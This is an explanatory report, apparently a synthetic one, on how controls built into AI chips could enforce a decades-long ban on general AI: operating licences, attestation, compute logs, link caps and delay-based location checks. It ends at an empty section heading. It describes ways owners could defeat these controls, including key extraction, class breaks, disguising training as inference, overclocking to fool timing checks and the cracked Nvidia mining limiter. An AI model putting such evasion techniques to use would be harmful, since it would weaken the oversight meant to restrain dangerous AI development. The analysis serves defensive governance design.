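# How long controls built into AI chips could enforce a ban on general AI

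## What a lasting ban would require of the chips

A general-AI ban would prohibit building AI with broad ability at or above human level, but narrow systems and tools would stay legal. Governments could enforce it with laws, inspectors and penalties. Some proposals would also use AI chips, the processors built for, or able to do, the heavy arithmetic of training and running AI models. A chip, or the sealed housing around it, can contain a feature that reports on or restricts the chip's use. The feature might check where the chip is, limit which other chips it can connect to, or stop it when a permission runs out. Much of the literature calls this a hardware-enabled mechanism; a plainer name is chip-embedded mechanism.

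The difficulty is time. Such a ban might have to hold for decades, and over decades chips, factories, cryptography and training methods all change.

### Why large training runs need so many chips

Nearly all current AI systems are neural networks, which are very large sets of numbers that turn an input into an output. Training means adjusting those numbers repeatedly until the network does well at some task. Running the trained network is called inference. Both consist mostly of multiplications and additions, which are counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Belfield (2024) put the training of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, at 2 × 10^21 FLOP and that of GPT-4 at 2 × 10^25, ten thousand times as much, in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*.

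No single chip can do that much computation in a useful time. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, performs at most 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so one H100 would need more than six centuries for GPT-4's training. Developers instead split the work among thousands of chips, which exchange partial results over very fast links. AI chips are much better suited to this work than ordinary processors because they have circuits that multiply whole grids of numbers at once, and large, fast memory to keep those circuits supplied.

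Chips differ in speed, so a rule that only counted them would soon be of little use. H100-equivalents solve this by comparing each chip's speed with that of an H100, so a chip that computes twice as fast counts as two. They measure how fast a set of chips can compute, whereas FLOP measure the total computation used in a training run.

Governments have good reason to start with the hardware. Anyone can easily copy software across a border, and good ideas about training spread even more easily. Harack, Trager and colleagues argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* that it is easier to put verifiable controls on chips than on data or algorithms, because chips are physical. Few companies make them, too. Belfield counts only one to three suppliers at many steps in the supply chain, compared with six to 59 manufacturers for each of the dual-use goods covered by the Nuclear Suppliers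 Group, an export-control body.

### Keys, signatures and the root of trust

A control built into a chip has to convince someone far away that the chip is obeying a rule. It does this with cryptography, using a few basic parts.

A private key is a long secret number stored inside the chip. It has a matching public key, which anyone may know. The chip combines a message with the private key to produce a signature, and anyone with the public key can use that signature to confirm that the message came from that chip and that nobody altered it on the way. Working out the private key from the public one is impractical with the methods and computers now known, but it may not remain so for the thirty years the scheme is meant to last.

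Firmware is the low-level software that starts and controls the chip. The manufacturer can usually update it to repair faults, but an attacker can try to use the same mechanism to install his own firmware. A secure chip therefore checks the manufacturer's signature on any new firmware before running it. The root of trust makes the first check. It consists of a secret key and a small piece of fixed code that runs before anything else. The fixed code checks the firmware, the firmware checks the next layer of software, and so on. An owner who extracts the key can sign false statements in the chip's name, and one who finds a flaw in the fixed code can load his own firmware. The manufacturer can't repair that flaw with an update, because the code can't be changed.

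Attestation uses these parts to show an inspector what firmware a chip has loaded. The inspector's computer sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip calculates a short fingerprint of its firmware, signs the fingerprint and the random number together, and sends the result back. The inspector's computer checks the signature against the public key on record and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved firmware. Because the random number changes each time, the owner can't replay an earlier answer. Attestation can also cover the chip's work, such as how many operations it spent on a training run. It proves nothing about a chip that has stopped responding, so several designs add an operating licence, a signed permission that expires and without which the chip stops or slows.

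### Two proposals for long limits

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) proposes a political programme with chips as its backstop. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, each at or above the level of the most capable humans. He wants the world to stop short of that combination and build "Tool AI", systems that may be extremely capable but lack at least one of the three properties or have it under firm control. Examples include a self-driving car, which is autonomous but narrow, and a very capable general system that cannot act on its own. He leaves open a later, deliberate decision to build something stronger.

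In *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of Keep the Future Human, Aguirre proposes starting with a cap of 10^27 FLOP on the total computing behind any model's output and a cap of 10^20 FLOP per second on the speed at which a model runs. He aims these caps, which the chips would enforce, at superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. For AGI he relies mainly on strict legal liability and licensing, because he thinks a cap would have to be quite low to prevent it. The 10^27 figure is therefore not a chip-enforced limit on general AI. He also expects the caps to become harder to maintain within about a decade.

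In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned of extinction from advanced AI, published a stricter proposal. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the full text of a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. Its central rule would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a thousandth of Aguirre's starting cap. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need advance approval, and inspectors representing the United States and China would have to be physically present and agree in writing. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would have no oversight. Existing models would have a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training, since the weights of many are already public and nobody can recall them.

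The draft pairs these totals with a limit on hardware. Any set of chips with more computing speed or memory than 16 H100s must be kept in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so the limit would affect few private individuals. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, which an owner could keep undeclared, would take about a week to reach the monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach the prohibition threshold of 10^24.

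The agreement has no end date, but Scher and colleagues expect the halt to last until researchers can make superintelligence safely, potentially decades. They also note that an AI chip is typically used for only a few years. The hardware under the treaty would therefore be replaced many times, and each generation would need its own working controls.

The draft prohibits superintelligence, which it defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. It also prohibits activities that materially advance towards superintelligence. This is narrower than a ban on general AI, but in practice the two come close, because Scher and colleagues want development to halt before anyone builds an AGI capable of automating AI research. Existing general models would stay in use. They count between 50 and 100 models that had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and they judged that running the models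 of August 2025 would not obviously do much to advance superintelligence. Anyone adopting the draft has to make that judgement again for the models that exist at signing. If it no longer holds, limits on training are not enough and the controls must also cover inference, which Scher and colleagues concede would be more invasive.

Under either proposal, no chip design could restrict a ban to general AI, because a chip can count operations but cannot tell from the count whether they went into a protein model or a general reasoner. The draft relies on people to make that distinction. Inspectors review the training code and data, while a technical body keeps a list of permitted methods and can authorise larger runs for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. A ban that allows narrow AI above the threshold will need these people permanently, however good the chip controls become.

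### Inspectors first, locks later

Scher and colleagues propose a coalition that starts with inspectors who have continuous physical access to the chips, without assuming that the locks already exist. The coalition develops tamper-resistant mechanisms as it goes. The treaty text lists chip-embedded mechanisms alongside cameras, measurements of power, heat and network traffic, declarations by the operator, and rerunning a declared job to see whether it gives the same result. If no combination of these methods gives enough assurance, the operator must switch the chips off, and inspectors confirm that they stay off. Outside the data centre, the plan also uses intelligence services, protected whistleblowers and restrictions on research.

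The locks are attractive because they would permit more use of the chips with fewer inspections. Researchers disagree about how soon they could be ready. Aguirre holds that the relevant chips already contain the hardware needed for a first version, and compares it to the features that lock a stolen phone. Scher and colleagues think current chips probably have weaknesses that would let owners bypass monitoring. They adopt an estimate from *Secure, Governable Chips*, a 2024 study by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, that it would take two to five years to develop mechanisms that hold against a capable state which cheats in secret and fears being caught. Because they have seen no significant progress since that study, they count the two to five years from late 2025. Harack and colleagues give a roughly similar timeline. They judged that rules on data-centre computing could not be verified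 in 2025 but could be after five years of serious effort.

The phone comparison seems weaker than it looks. A phone's lock protects the owner from a thief, but these chip controls would have to restrain the owner, who has unlimited physical access to the chip and may be a government. Aguirre's first version could well restrain companies and smugglers, which would be useful, but that is not evidence that the same features would restrain a state.

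### What "effective" means

No enforcement scheme makes a violation impossible for ever, so the useful standard is a race between two clocks. Breakout time runs from the decision to break the ban to a finished forbidden system. Enforcement is effective as long as

breakout time > time to detect the violation + time to respond to it.

Breakout time has two main parts: the time the violator needs to get enough chips and free them from their controls, and the time it then needs to train the system. If the forbidden system needs *D* FLOP and the violator has *N* H100-equivalents, each doing about 10^15 useful operations a second, training takes roughly *D* / (*N* × 10^15) seconds. Scher and colleagues calculated this training time for their own two thresholds, assuming 8-bit arithmetic and chips that run at half their peak speed. The last column gives the same calculation for Aguirre's cap.

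| H100-equivalents | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | under 2 minutes | 2.8 hours | 117 days |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | 3.2 years |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | 32 years |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | 320 years |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | 2,000 years |

Under the draft, a state accused of a violation has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the United States and China both agree to a challenge inspection, the host has another 24 hours to open the site. A data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents could pass the prohibited threshold before the explanation was due. That alone would not be a catastrophe, since Scher and colleagues chose 10^24 FLOP as a level at which they did not expect models to be dangerous, given the algorithms of 2025. But they say nobody knows what scale of training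 would be dangerous. The value of *D* is therefore a guess, and the answer differs by a factor of a thousand between the last two columns.

The draft acknowledges the objection that leaving the chips in existence makes breakout time too short. If states dismantled the chips and the factories, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild them. The draft gives up that delay to keep the benefits of existing AI, and relies on monitoring and a willingness to act. A lock on the chips therefore has to restore some of the lost time, but it need not be unbreakable. A lock that takes a state six months to defeat is adequate if other states notice at once and can act within three months, but useless if the state already did that work in a laboratory, on a few chips that nobody noticed were missing.

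This balance can shift over the years in several ways. Someone who learns to defeat the lock on one chip may be able to do the same easily on every chip of that design. Owners may hide chips made before the rules began, which have no lock. A new factory outside the regime can add to *N* without inspectors knowing. As computers and methods of attack improve, someone may break the cryptography behind the signatures and forge permissions that the chips accept. More efficient training lowers *D*, until a number of chips that was once harmless is enough. A state can also leave the agreement, putting its data centres out of the inspectors' reach and leaving the other members to decide how to respond.

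## Choosing the lock: operating licences and limits on use

Nobody can reliably switch off a chip that a violator has hidden, because it may be in an unknown building with no internet connection and shielding that blocks radio, where a command to stop would never reach it. An operating licence avoids this problem because the chip stops unless it receives a new licence. If inspectors find that chips have gone missing, the licensing body doesn't issue the next one. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, calls this a dead man's switch, after the handle that stops a train when the driver lets go. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, call it offline licensing. The chip never has to go online, since the owner can carry the licence to it on a memory stick.

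### From request to expiry

The exchange starts with the chip's identity. The manufacturer gives each chip a permanent number, and each licence carries the number of the one chip it is for. Otherwise an owner could load a single licence onto ten thousand chips.

The owner might also load the same licence onto the same chip repeatedly, so the chip needs a way to recognise an old one. O'Gara and colleagues describe one solution, a counter, in which licences are numbered upwards from zero and the chip rejects numbers it has already passed. This requires protected memory that keeps the last number while the power is off. The alternative is a nonce, a random number that the chip generates for one use. The chip sends out the nonce, the licensing body signs a licence for it, and the chip accepts only a licence that matches. Petrie puts the chance that a new 128-bit nonce repeats any of 36 trillion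 earlier ones at about 10^-25, as long as the numbers are random.

With counters, a licensing body can issue the next ten numbered licences in advance. This is convenient for a remote site, but the owner can still use any that remain after a dispute with the licensing body. With nonces, the body can't issue a licence until the chip has generated a nonce for it.

The licensing body signs each licence, so the owner can't forge one. The licence also sets an allowance, the amount of work the chip may do before it needs a new licence. A meter on the chip could measure this work in hours, energy, operations or data moved to memory. O'Gara and colleagues report that Petrie earlier argued for measuring it in clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip, because they are fairly easy to count securely and roughly track the number of operations.

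In Petrie's design, the allowance is zero whenever the chip powers up. A valid licence adds to it, each authorised operation reduces it by one, and the essential circuits halt when it reaches zero. Someone who steals chips from a warehouse therefore cannot use them. But a power cut also wipes out the allowance, so a whole data centre would need new licences before it could start work again.

A chip whose allowance has run out can also slow down instead of stopping. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), RAND, an American research institute, described a version in which an expired chip falls back to 1% of its performance. Ansari notes that this resembles Intel On Demand, a commercial product that lets Intel's customers buy licences to unlock functions already present in their chips. The basic mechanism is therefore ordinary, but Intel only has to make cheating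 more trouble than paying, which is much easier than restraining a government.

### Where to put the lock

The quickest option is new firmware for existing types of chip. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, think such firmware may be able to make a chip require occasional authorisation from its manufacturer or a regulator. The H100 already checks the manufacturer's signature on its firmware, so an owner couldn't just delete the licence check. The manufacturer would have to help introduce the new firmware, because nobody else can sign it.

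These controls would depend on hardware that wasn't designed to resist physical attack. Manufacturers designed the security features of current chips for cloud companies that rent one machine to several customers, and Ansari cites RAND's finding that these features don't protect the chip from physical attack. Petrie and Aarne warn that some chips will accept unsigned firmware if an attacker physically disturbs them at the right moment during start-up. If an attacker has to get past only one check, a single success could become a class break, a defeat that others can easily repeat on every chip of the same design.

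Petrie's answer is to spread thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each with its own random-number generator, signature check and allowance. Each block would also do a simple job that the chip needs, such as adding numbers or routing data, and would stop when its allowance ran out. A fault in one part spoils the whole computation, so an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits they control. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on an H100.

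The blocks in the main design hold only a public key, so an attacker who reads one learns no secret. Petrie would mix in other kinds of block, some using different mathematics and some using no cryptography, so that a mathematical breakthrough would not unlock the whole chip. This is a sensible precaution for a scheme that has to last for decades. But the manufacturer would build the public key into the circuit, so nobody could replace it as it aged. Ansari also doubts the transistor budget. Makers of smartcards and payment terminals have had to add circuitry to resist electrical snooping, and a budget of 40,000 transistors seems to leave little room for similar protection.

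Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose a system called flexHEG, which adds a separate "guarantee processor" between the AI chip and the rest of the world. This processor sits inside a sealed enclosure that detects tampering. All instructions and data going in or out pass through it, and it can encrypt what leaves or block the chip. An operating licence would be one of many rules it could enforce. Approved parties could change the rules with a firmware update, and the processor could block the chip if the owner missed the deadline for installing an update, which might come every three months.

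This flexibility makes the design attractive for a long ban. Petrie's security blocks can allow work or halt it, whereas a guarantee processor could enforce a rule that nobody had thought of when the chip left the factory. The guarantee processor is also much smaller and simpler than the AI chip, so its designers could publish the whole design for rival governments to examine.

The extra work is considerable. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting everything an H100 sends over NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between chips, would take the equivalent of about 3% of the chip's computing power, and encrypting all traffic to its main memory about 11%. Ansari adds that a lone guard is a single point of failure and that the overhead of passing all traffic through it is still unknown. Engineers could put the guard inside the AI chip or retrofit it, perhaps by replacing the network card that connects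 a server to the rest of the data centre. A retrofitted guard would be available sooner but easier to disconnect.

Any lock inside the chip will take years to spread. Petrie and Aarne allow one to four years to get a change into all leading designs and another 2.7 to 3.9 years before older chips stop being useful for frontier work, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. Ansari, relying on *Secure, Governable Chips*, gives 18 months to four years for development and another four years for wide deployment. If manufacturers began in January 2027, most frontier computing would run on chips with locks somewhere between late 2030 and early 2035. A ban on general AI may lengthen this timeline. The replacement estimate assumes that the world's stock of AI chips keeps growing as fast as it has, but a ban could easily slow that growth, which Petrie and Aarne point out would leave older chips useful for longer.

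Ansari rates each mechanism as deployable now, near-term (needing only engineering), requiring research and development (plausible but without a working prototype) or speculative. Hardware off-switches and hardware-enforced licences require research and development. Ansari rates licence checks that use security features already on sale as near-term, though not against a state. For domestic rules, where cloud companies co-operate, Ansari would use the existing counters on chips, and for international rules, enclosed guarantee processors. A ban could follow the same order, starting with firmware licences while inspectors are still on site. A manufacturer could put Petrie's blocks and the guarantee processor on the same chip instead of choosing between them.

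Lennart Heim, who studies the governance of computing power, has objected that software might work as well as controls built into chips. It would be quicker to introduce, because cloud companies already record customers' chip-hours, power and network use for billing, and can already suspend accounts. Software in a protected area of a processor can also produce signed records of a training job.

Petrie and Aarne reply, in their comparison of the options, that signed records show what ran in the protected area but don't stop the owner from running something else outside it. Software can therefore help to verify past work, but it can't prevent forbidden work. They think this may be enough inside one country, where a company would struggle to hide a major effort to beat the system. Heim's objection is a good one for a regulator dealing with cloud companies, or for a treaty with inspectors permanently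 on site. It is much weaker when the suspect owns the data centre and has sent the inspectors away.

### How long a licence should last

Suppose each licence allows a fixed amount of computing. At the rate used for the breakout times above, about 10^15 useful operations a second, an H100 performs 8.64 × 10^19 operations a day. A one-day licence would allow that many operations, and a one-week licence seven times as many.

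Now suppose an owner diverts *N* chips to a forbidden training run. The licensing body takes *T* days to find out, and the last renewal happens just before it does. If a licence lasts *L* days, the most the owner can compute is

*N* × (*T* + *L*) × 8.64 × 10^19 operations.

The table gives this limit for 10,000 diverted chips, first if the licensing body discovers the diversion immediately and then if it takes 30 days. The last two columns show the number of renewals over 20 years for chips that run continuously at full speed.

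| Licence length | Forbidden computing, found at once | Forbidden computing, found after 30 days | Renewals per chip | Renewals for a million chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 8.6 × 10^23 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 7,305 | 7.3 billion |
| 1 week | 6.0 × 10^24 | 3.2 × 10^25 | 1,044 | 1.0 billion |
| 30 days | 2.6 × 10^25 | 5.2 × 10^25 | 244 | 244 million |
| 90 days | 7.8 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 81 | 81 million |
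| 1 year | 3.2 × 10^26 | 3.4 × 10^26 | 20 | 20 million |

Only the one-day licence keeps 10,000 chips below the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 operations, and only if someone notices the cheating immediately. A 30-day licence leaves enough computing for a training run the size of GPT-4's. Until someone notices, the licensing body keeps renewing the violator's licences like everyone else's. If that goes on for a month, cutting the licence from a week to a day reduces the computing the violator gets by only about a sixth and requires seven times as many renewals.

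Setting *L* far below *T* therefore makes little sense. The draft treaty's steps of complaint, explanation and inspection take about a week, so a one-week licence seems reasonable for a compute limit near 10^24. A much shorter licence would help only if the body could refuse renewal before hearing the accused state's explanation. With Aguirre's starting cap of 10^27, a 90-day licence would leave a wide margin against 10,000 diverted chips, but none against 100,000. No practical licence is short enough to keep 100,000 chips under the 10^24 limit, which they would pass in 2.8 hours. Nobody could move that many chips in secret, but a government that expelled its inspectors would already have the chips installed.

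Renewing a million licences a day takes about 12 signatures a second, which a computer can easily handle. Petrie's design needs many more, because every block on a chip needs its own licence. With ten thousand blocks on each of a million chips, daily renewal would take about 116,000 signatures a second. Petrie also expects each chip to send out about 10 kilobytes of nonces, which could worry owners who fear leaks and deliberately keep their data centres without an outside connection.

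Failed renewals are likely to annoy owners more. If one renewal in 100,000 failed, daily licensing would stop ten chips a day in a fleet of a million, and one stopped chip can hold up the thousands that share its training job. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, to leave time to repair a broken connection. Owners could also renew early, but they would then hold two allowances at once, and the formula would have to count both.

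These figures assume that chips stay as fast as an H100. A chip ten times faster would use up the same one-day allowance in under two and a half hours. The licensing body would have to issue ten times as many licences or raise the allowance for each chip. If it raised the allowance without reducing the number of chips, the forbidden computing in the table would rise by the same factor.

### If the licensing body disappears

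Unless a licence scheme is designed otherwise, every chip would stop within the length of one licence if the licensing body lost its keys, ran out of money or collapsed in a war. Petrie lists deliberate destruction of the keys as a form of attack, and recommends keeping encrypted copies in several places. But each copy could be stolen, and a thief with the keys could issue unlimited licences. He therefore also recommends requiring several independent parties to sign each licence, and using different keys for different batches of chips.

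If the scheme failed open, chips would keep working when they lost contact with the licensing body. Hospitals and power companies that had come to depend on AI would prefer this. But an owner who wanted to escape the ban could unplug the network cable, and the chip could not distinguish this from the collapse of the licensing body.

The fallback to 1% performance is a compromise between the two, but it is too weak for very large fleets. Ten thousand slowed chips have the computing power of 100 at full speed and would need nearly four months to reach 10^24 FLOP. A million slowed chips match 10,000 at full speed and would get there in 28 hours. The slow mode would therefore also have to cut the links between servers. Each server could still run an existing model of modest size, but an owner could not easily combine them for training.

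If the chips failed closed, everybody would know within days, but every owner would have a respectable reason to start breaking the locks. Failing open could go unnoticed for years. The licensing body will probably suffer at least one serious interruption over several decades, so the designers should plan for it. It seems better to have the chips fail closed into a slow, isolated mode and to name in advance a successor that already holds copies of the keys.

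### Limits on what licensed chips do

A plain operating licence covers any kind of work. Designers could add narrower limits on how much computing goes into one model, how many chips can work together, or what sort of job the chips run.

Counting operations is easy on one chip. The H100 already has counters for operations, instructions, memory accesses, link traffic and power, although Ansari considers them weak against a determined owner because they were built for debugging and are accessible to firmware. Counting is harder when thousands of chips train a model together. Petrie and Aarne describe a method in which each chip's guarantee processor keeps a log of operation counts, starting with its own chip's count at zero. Whenever the chip sends data to another, the processor attaches the log. The receiving processor adds any entries it lacks and, where both logs list the same chip, keeps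 the higher count. The sum of the entries is the total computing that could have influenced the result.

The separate entries prevent double counting. Say one chip does 2,000 operations and sends the result to another, which does 1,000 more and sends it back. If the chips kept only running totals, the first would add the incoming 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. With separate entries, it gets the correct total of 3,000. Petrie and Aarne calculate that a log covering a million sources would take about 30 megabytes, very little compared with the gigabytes that AI chips normally exchange.

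The weak point is data from outside. An owner could stop a run just below the limit, save the half-trained model, and later load it as ordinary data, so that the count starts again from zero. Petrie and Aarne suggest having an auditor vouch for outside data or having the processor delay it. With a limit of 10^26 FLOP and a three-month delay, an owner would need ten restarts and at least 30 months to reach 10^27 FLOP.

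Distillation, in which a small model trains on a large model's answers, raises the same difficulty. If the answers stay on monitored chips, the large model's operations stay in the log. If the answers leave those chips and return as plain text, an auditor has to recognise them. The count also misses work that produced no message, such as failed attempts to generate training examples. Ansari puts on-chip counting in the research and development group.

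Caps on the links between chips would limit the size of a cluster instead. Ansari describes a proposal to keep communication outside an approved group of chips below 1 gigabyte a second. The proposal came out of a request for comment by the US export-control agency. NVLink can carry 900 gigabytes a second within a group. The cap would control which chips can exchange data quickly, but it wouldn't show what they compute or stop separate groups from exchanging results slowly.

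Slow exchange may be good enough for training. Ansari reports that start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) across continents at ordinary internet speeds. In one project, INTELLECT-1, the machines synchronised only once every 38 minutes. At two bytes per parameter, a copy of a 10-billion-parameter model is 20 gigabytes, which would cross a link capped at 1 gigabyte a second in 20 seconds. A trillion-parameter model would take about 33 minutes, which is still less than 38. It is unclear whether such methods can keep up with the best models, but the cap doesn't look like a lasting obstacle. O'Gara and colleagues expect decentralised training to weaken link limits much more than licences, since each chip needs its own licence wherever it is.

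Guarantee processors could enforce a stricter version, in which a chip encrypts its data so that only chips on an approved list can read it. But Ansari rates on-chip link limits as speculative, and rates limits on cluster size through other data-centre equipment as near-term.

A ban that restricts training but not inference gives operators a reason to disguise training as inference. Petrie and Aarne give the example of a developer who claims to spend 80% of a data centre's computing on inference and 20% on training, while using all of it for one large training run. Software can often recognise AI training from power use, network traffic, memory traffic and how busy the chips are. Ansari cites classifiers that identified it with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. If the error rate were the same for every kind of job, the software would still mislabel 500 jobs a day at a site that runs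 10,000. Nobody has systematically tested the method on operators who disguise their work. Ansari considers it deployable now where operators co-operate, and in the near term where they don't. The second estimate seems optimistic, because training and inference may become harder to tell apart by these measurements.

A guarantee processor could identify a chip's workload more reliably than guessing from power and traffic. Developers would declare each operation, and the processor would recompute a random sample to check the declarations. Petrie and Aarne estimate that each chip would produce about 10 kilobytes of declarations a second, or a gigabyte a second for 100,000 chips, so the processors would have to share the checking. An inspector would then have a reliable list of operations, but would still have to decide whether a run that mixes training and inference counts as training.

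Nvidia has tried to limit one use of its own chips. In February 2021 it launched a graphics card that ran games at full speed but mined Ethereum, a cryptocurrency, at about half speed. Miners had been buying up cards that Nvidia wanted to sell to gamers, so it offered miners separate cards. Nvidia said that the driver, the firmware and the chip all took part in the check for mining. In March it accidentally released a driver that removed the limit. It put a revised limiter on more models from May, but independent programmers recovered part of the lost speed later that year and all of it by May 2022. Ethereum abandoned mining that September, so the limit no longer mattered.

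The limiter lasted about 15 months against people with modest resources and a small profit at stake. Once one group had written the software, everyone else could download it, which is how a class break spreads. The comparison is somewhat unfair to a treaty, since the miners broke no law and faced no inspectors. The cards also had no licences to renew, so Nvidia could not withhold permission from owners who had removed the limit. Combining a usage limit with an operating licence would at least let the licensing body demand a repaired version before the next renewal.

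### Foster's licensing bill

Chip licences could enter American law before any treaty exists. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat in the House and a former particle physicist, plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require licences to operate advanced processors. Each processor would have to verify its licence before connecting, according to the news site Infobae, which drew on reporting by MIT Technology Review.

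In 2025 Reuters reported that Foster was preparing a bill under which regulators would write rules for tracking exported chips and preventing unlicensed ones from starting up. In a talk that May, *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*, Foster (2025) proposed time-limited licences and international co-operation on licensing.

The Chip Security Act, which he co-sponsors, would require chipmakers to track the location of advanced processors and tell the government if they suspect diversion, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. The act provides no means of disabling a diverted chip. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that by early December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed.

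Foster's aim is to stop smuggling. Licences for that purpose could last for months and allow any kind of work, because they only need to establish that the chip is with its authorised owner. They would still put a mechanism for requesting, signing and expiring licences into a large number of chips, and give engineers several years' practice at renewing licences. A treaty could later use the same mechanism with shorter licences, provided other governments did not have to depend on a key held in Washington.

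## Checking where the chips are

Regular location checks could shorten *T*, the number of days a licensing body takes to find out that an owner has diverted chips. They can't do more than that, because a chip found in the wrong country keeps computing until its licence runs out or someone seizes it.

### Measuring distance by delay

The leading method uses the speed of light. A trusted server, known as a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends it back, and the server times the exchange. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. If the exchange takes 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most five of them travelling each way, so the chip is within about 1,000 km of the server. In general,

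maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time / 2.

The chip is usually much closer than this, because signing takes time and cables rarely run straight. The server could subtract the signing time to get a tighter limit, but only if the owner can't make the chip sign faster. A cautious designer would also assume that signals travel at nearly 300 km per millisecond, the speed of radio through air. At that speed, a chip with a private radio link could be up to 1,500 km away and still reply in 10 milliseconds.

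An owner can delay a chip's reply but can't make it arrive early, so they can only make the chip look farther away than it is. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* likewise says that tampering widens the area where the chip might be, which is itself suspicious.

If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip in a local data centre in 1 millisecond, the chip must be within 100 km. If smugglers move the chip to Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, its reply will take at least 26 milliseconds through fibre or 17 by radio, however good their equipment is. But an honest owner's chip in Singapore might also take 26 milliseconds to reply if its connection is very poor. The server then couldn't rule out Shenzhen, and the owner would need a better connection to prove the chip wasn't there.

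A slow reply doesn't prove that a chip is far away, because the owner may have caused the delay. Only a fast reply to a server elsewhere can therefore show that a chip has left Shenzhen. Each server's reply time limits the chip to a circle around that server, and with several servers, the chip must be where all the circles overlap. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* describes a system with a dozen or more servers.

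The result is still coarse. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, of about 20 miles (32 km) at best, or about a third of a millisecond of round-trip time in fibre. That is enough to tell Singapore from Shenzhen, but not from Johor, the Malaysian city across the strait. It also can't tell a declared data centre from a warehouse down the road, which matters because the draft treaty confines large groups of chips to declared facilities.

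Satellite positioning is a weaker basis for enforcement than measuring delay, although it looks more precise. A satellite receiver works out its own position from signals that anyone nearby can imitate, and the owner controls what reaches the antenna. With delay, someone other than the owner makes the measurement. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* adds that satellite signals often can't get through the walls of a data centre.

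Internet addresses are even weaker evidence of where a chip is. In October 2026 Lava, a security firm, found 32 of Nvidia's B300 chips on addresses that appeared to be in China. According to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026), Lava warned that the owner could have routed the traffic through China while the hardware was elsewhere. The same method would also make chips in China appear to be in another country.

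### Proving which chip replied

The timing shows that something within range holds the chip's key, but this locates the chip only if the key has never left it. An owner who extracted the key could put it in a cheap computer in Singapore, which would answer every challenge on time while the real chip worked in another country. Without the key, the computer would have to forward each challenge to the distant chip and wait for the signature, and the extra delay would reveal the deception.

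Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying a chip without the key, using small manufacturing differences that make nominally identical chips behave slightly differently. Laor, Mehanna and colleagues (2022), in *DRAWNAPART*, had already used such differences to track website visitors. Their code timed the visitor's graphics chip while one part did nearly all the work, then repeated this for each part. The resulting pattern of speeds helped distinguish otherwise identical devices.

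In Tee and Happel's test, different parts of the chip race to read a shared counter and add one to it over many rounds, and the order in which they succeed forms the fingerprint. A starting number, called a seed, determines which parts take part and how long each waits. Before the chip is sold, the manufacturer or regulator runs the test with many seeds and records the results. Later, a server sends the chip one of those seeds, compares the new fingerprint with the recorded one, and retires the seed so the response can't be replayed.

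Tee and Happel tested the fingerprints on 24 Nvidia H200s, running each of two seeds ten times on every chip. Matching a single new run to the closest recorded fingerprint identified the right chip 98.8% of the time, and taking the better match from two runs raised this to 100%. With so few chips, that result is compatible with an error rate of 1.5%, which would mean 15,000 wrong answers in a fleet of a million. A fleet that size would also include many more chips with nearly identical fingerprints. Tee and Happel acknowledge that they have not yet shown that the fingerprints stay the same after transport, restarts and changes of temperature.

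Timing is a harder problem because each run takes about 2.9 seconds, which the server has to include in the expected response time. If an owner made the test run 1% faster, perhaps by overclocking the chip, he would gain 29 milliseconds. He could then move the chip 2,900 km, farther than from Singapore to Shenzhen, without the response arriving late. Tee and Happel recognise this danger and say that establishing the test's security would take repeated attempts to break it. At its present speed, the test looks more useful during inspections, when an inspector next to the chip already knows where it is and only needs to confirm that it is the registered one.

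Unlike public keys, the recorded fingerprints would have to stay secret, because anyone who stole them could answer future checks without the chip. Weekly checks for five years would use 260 seeds, and recording eight runs for each seed, as in the experiment, would take about 1 hour 40 minutes per chip. That seems reasonable for a chip costing tens of thousands of dollars. Tee and Happel suggest developing many different tests, so that an attacker who had beaten the known ones would still risk being caught by a new one.

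### Silent chips and remote users

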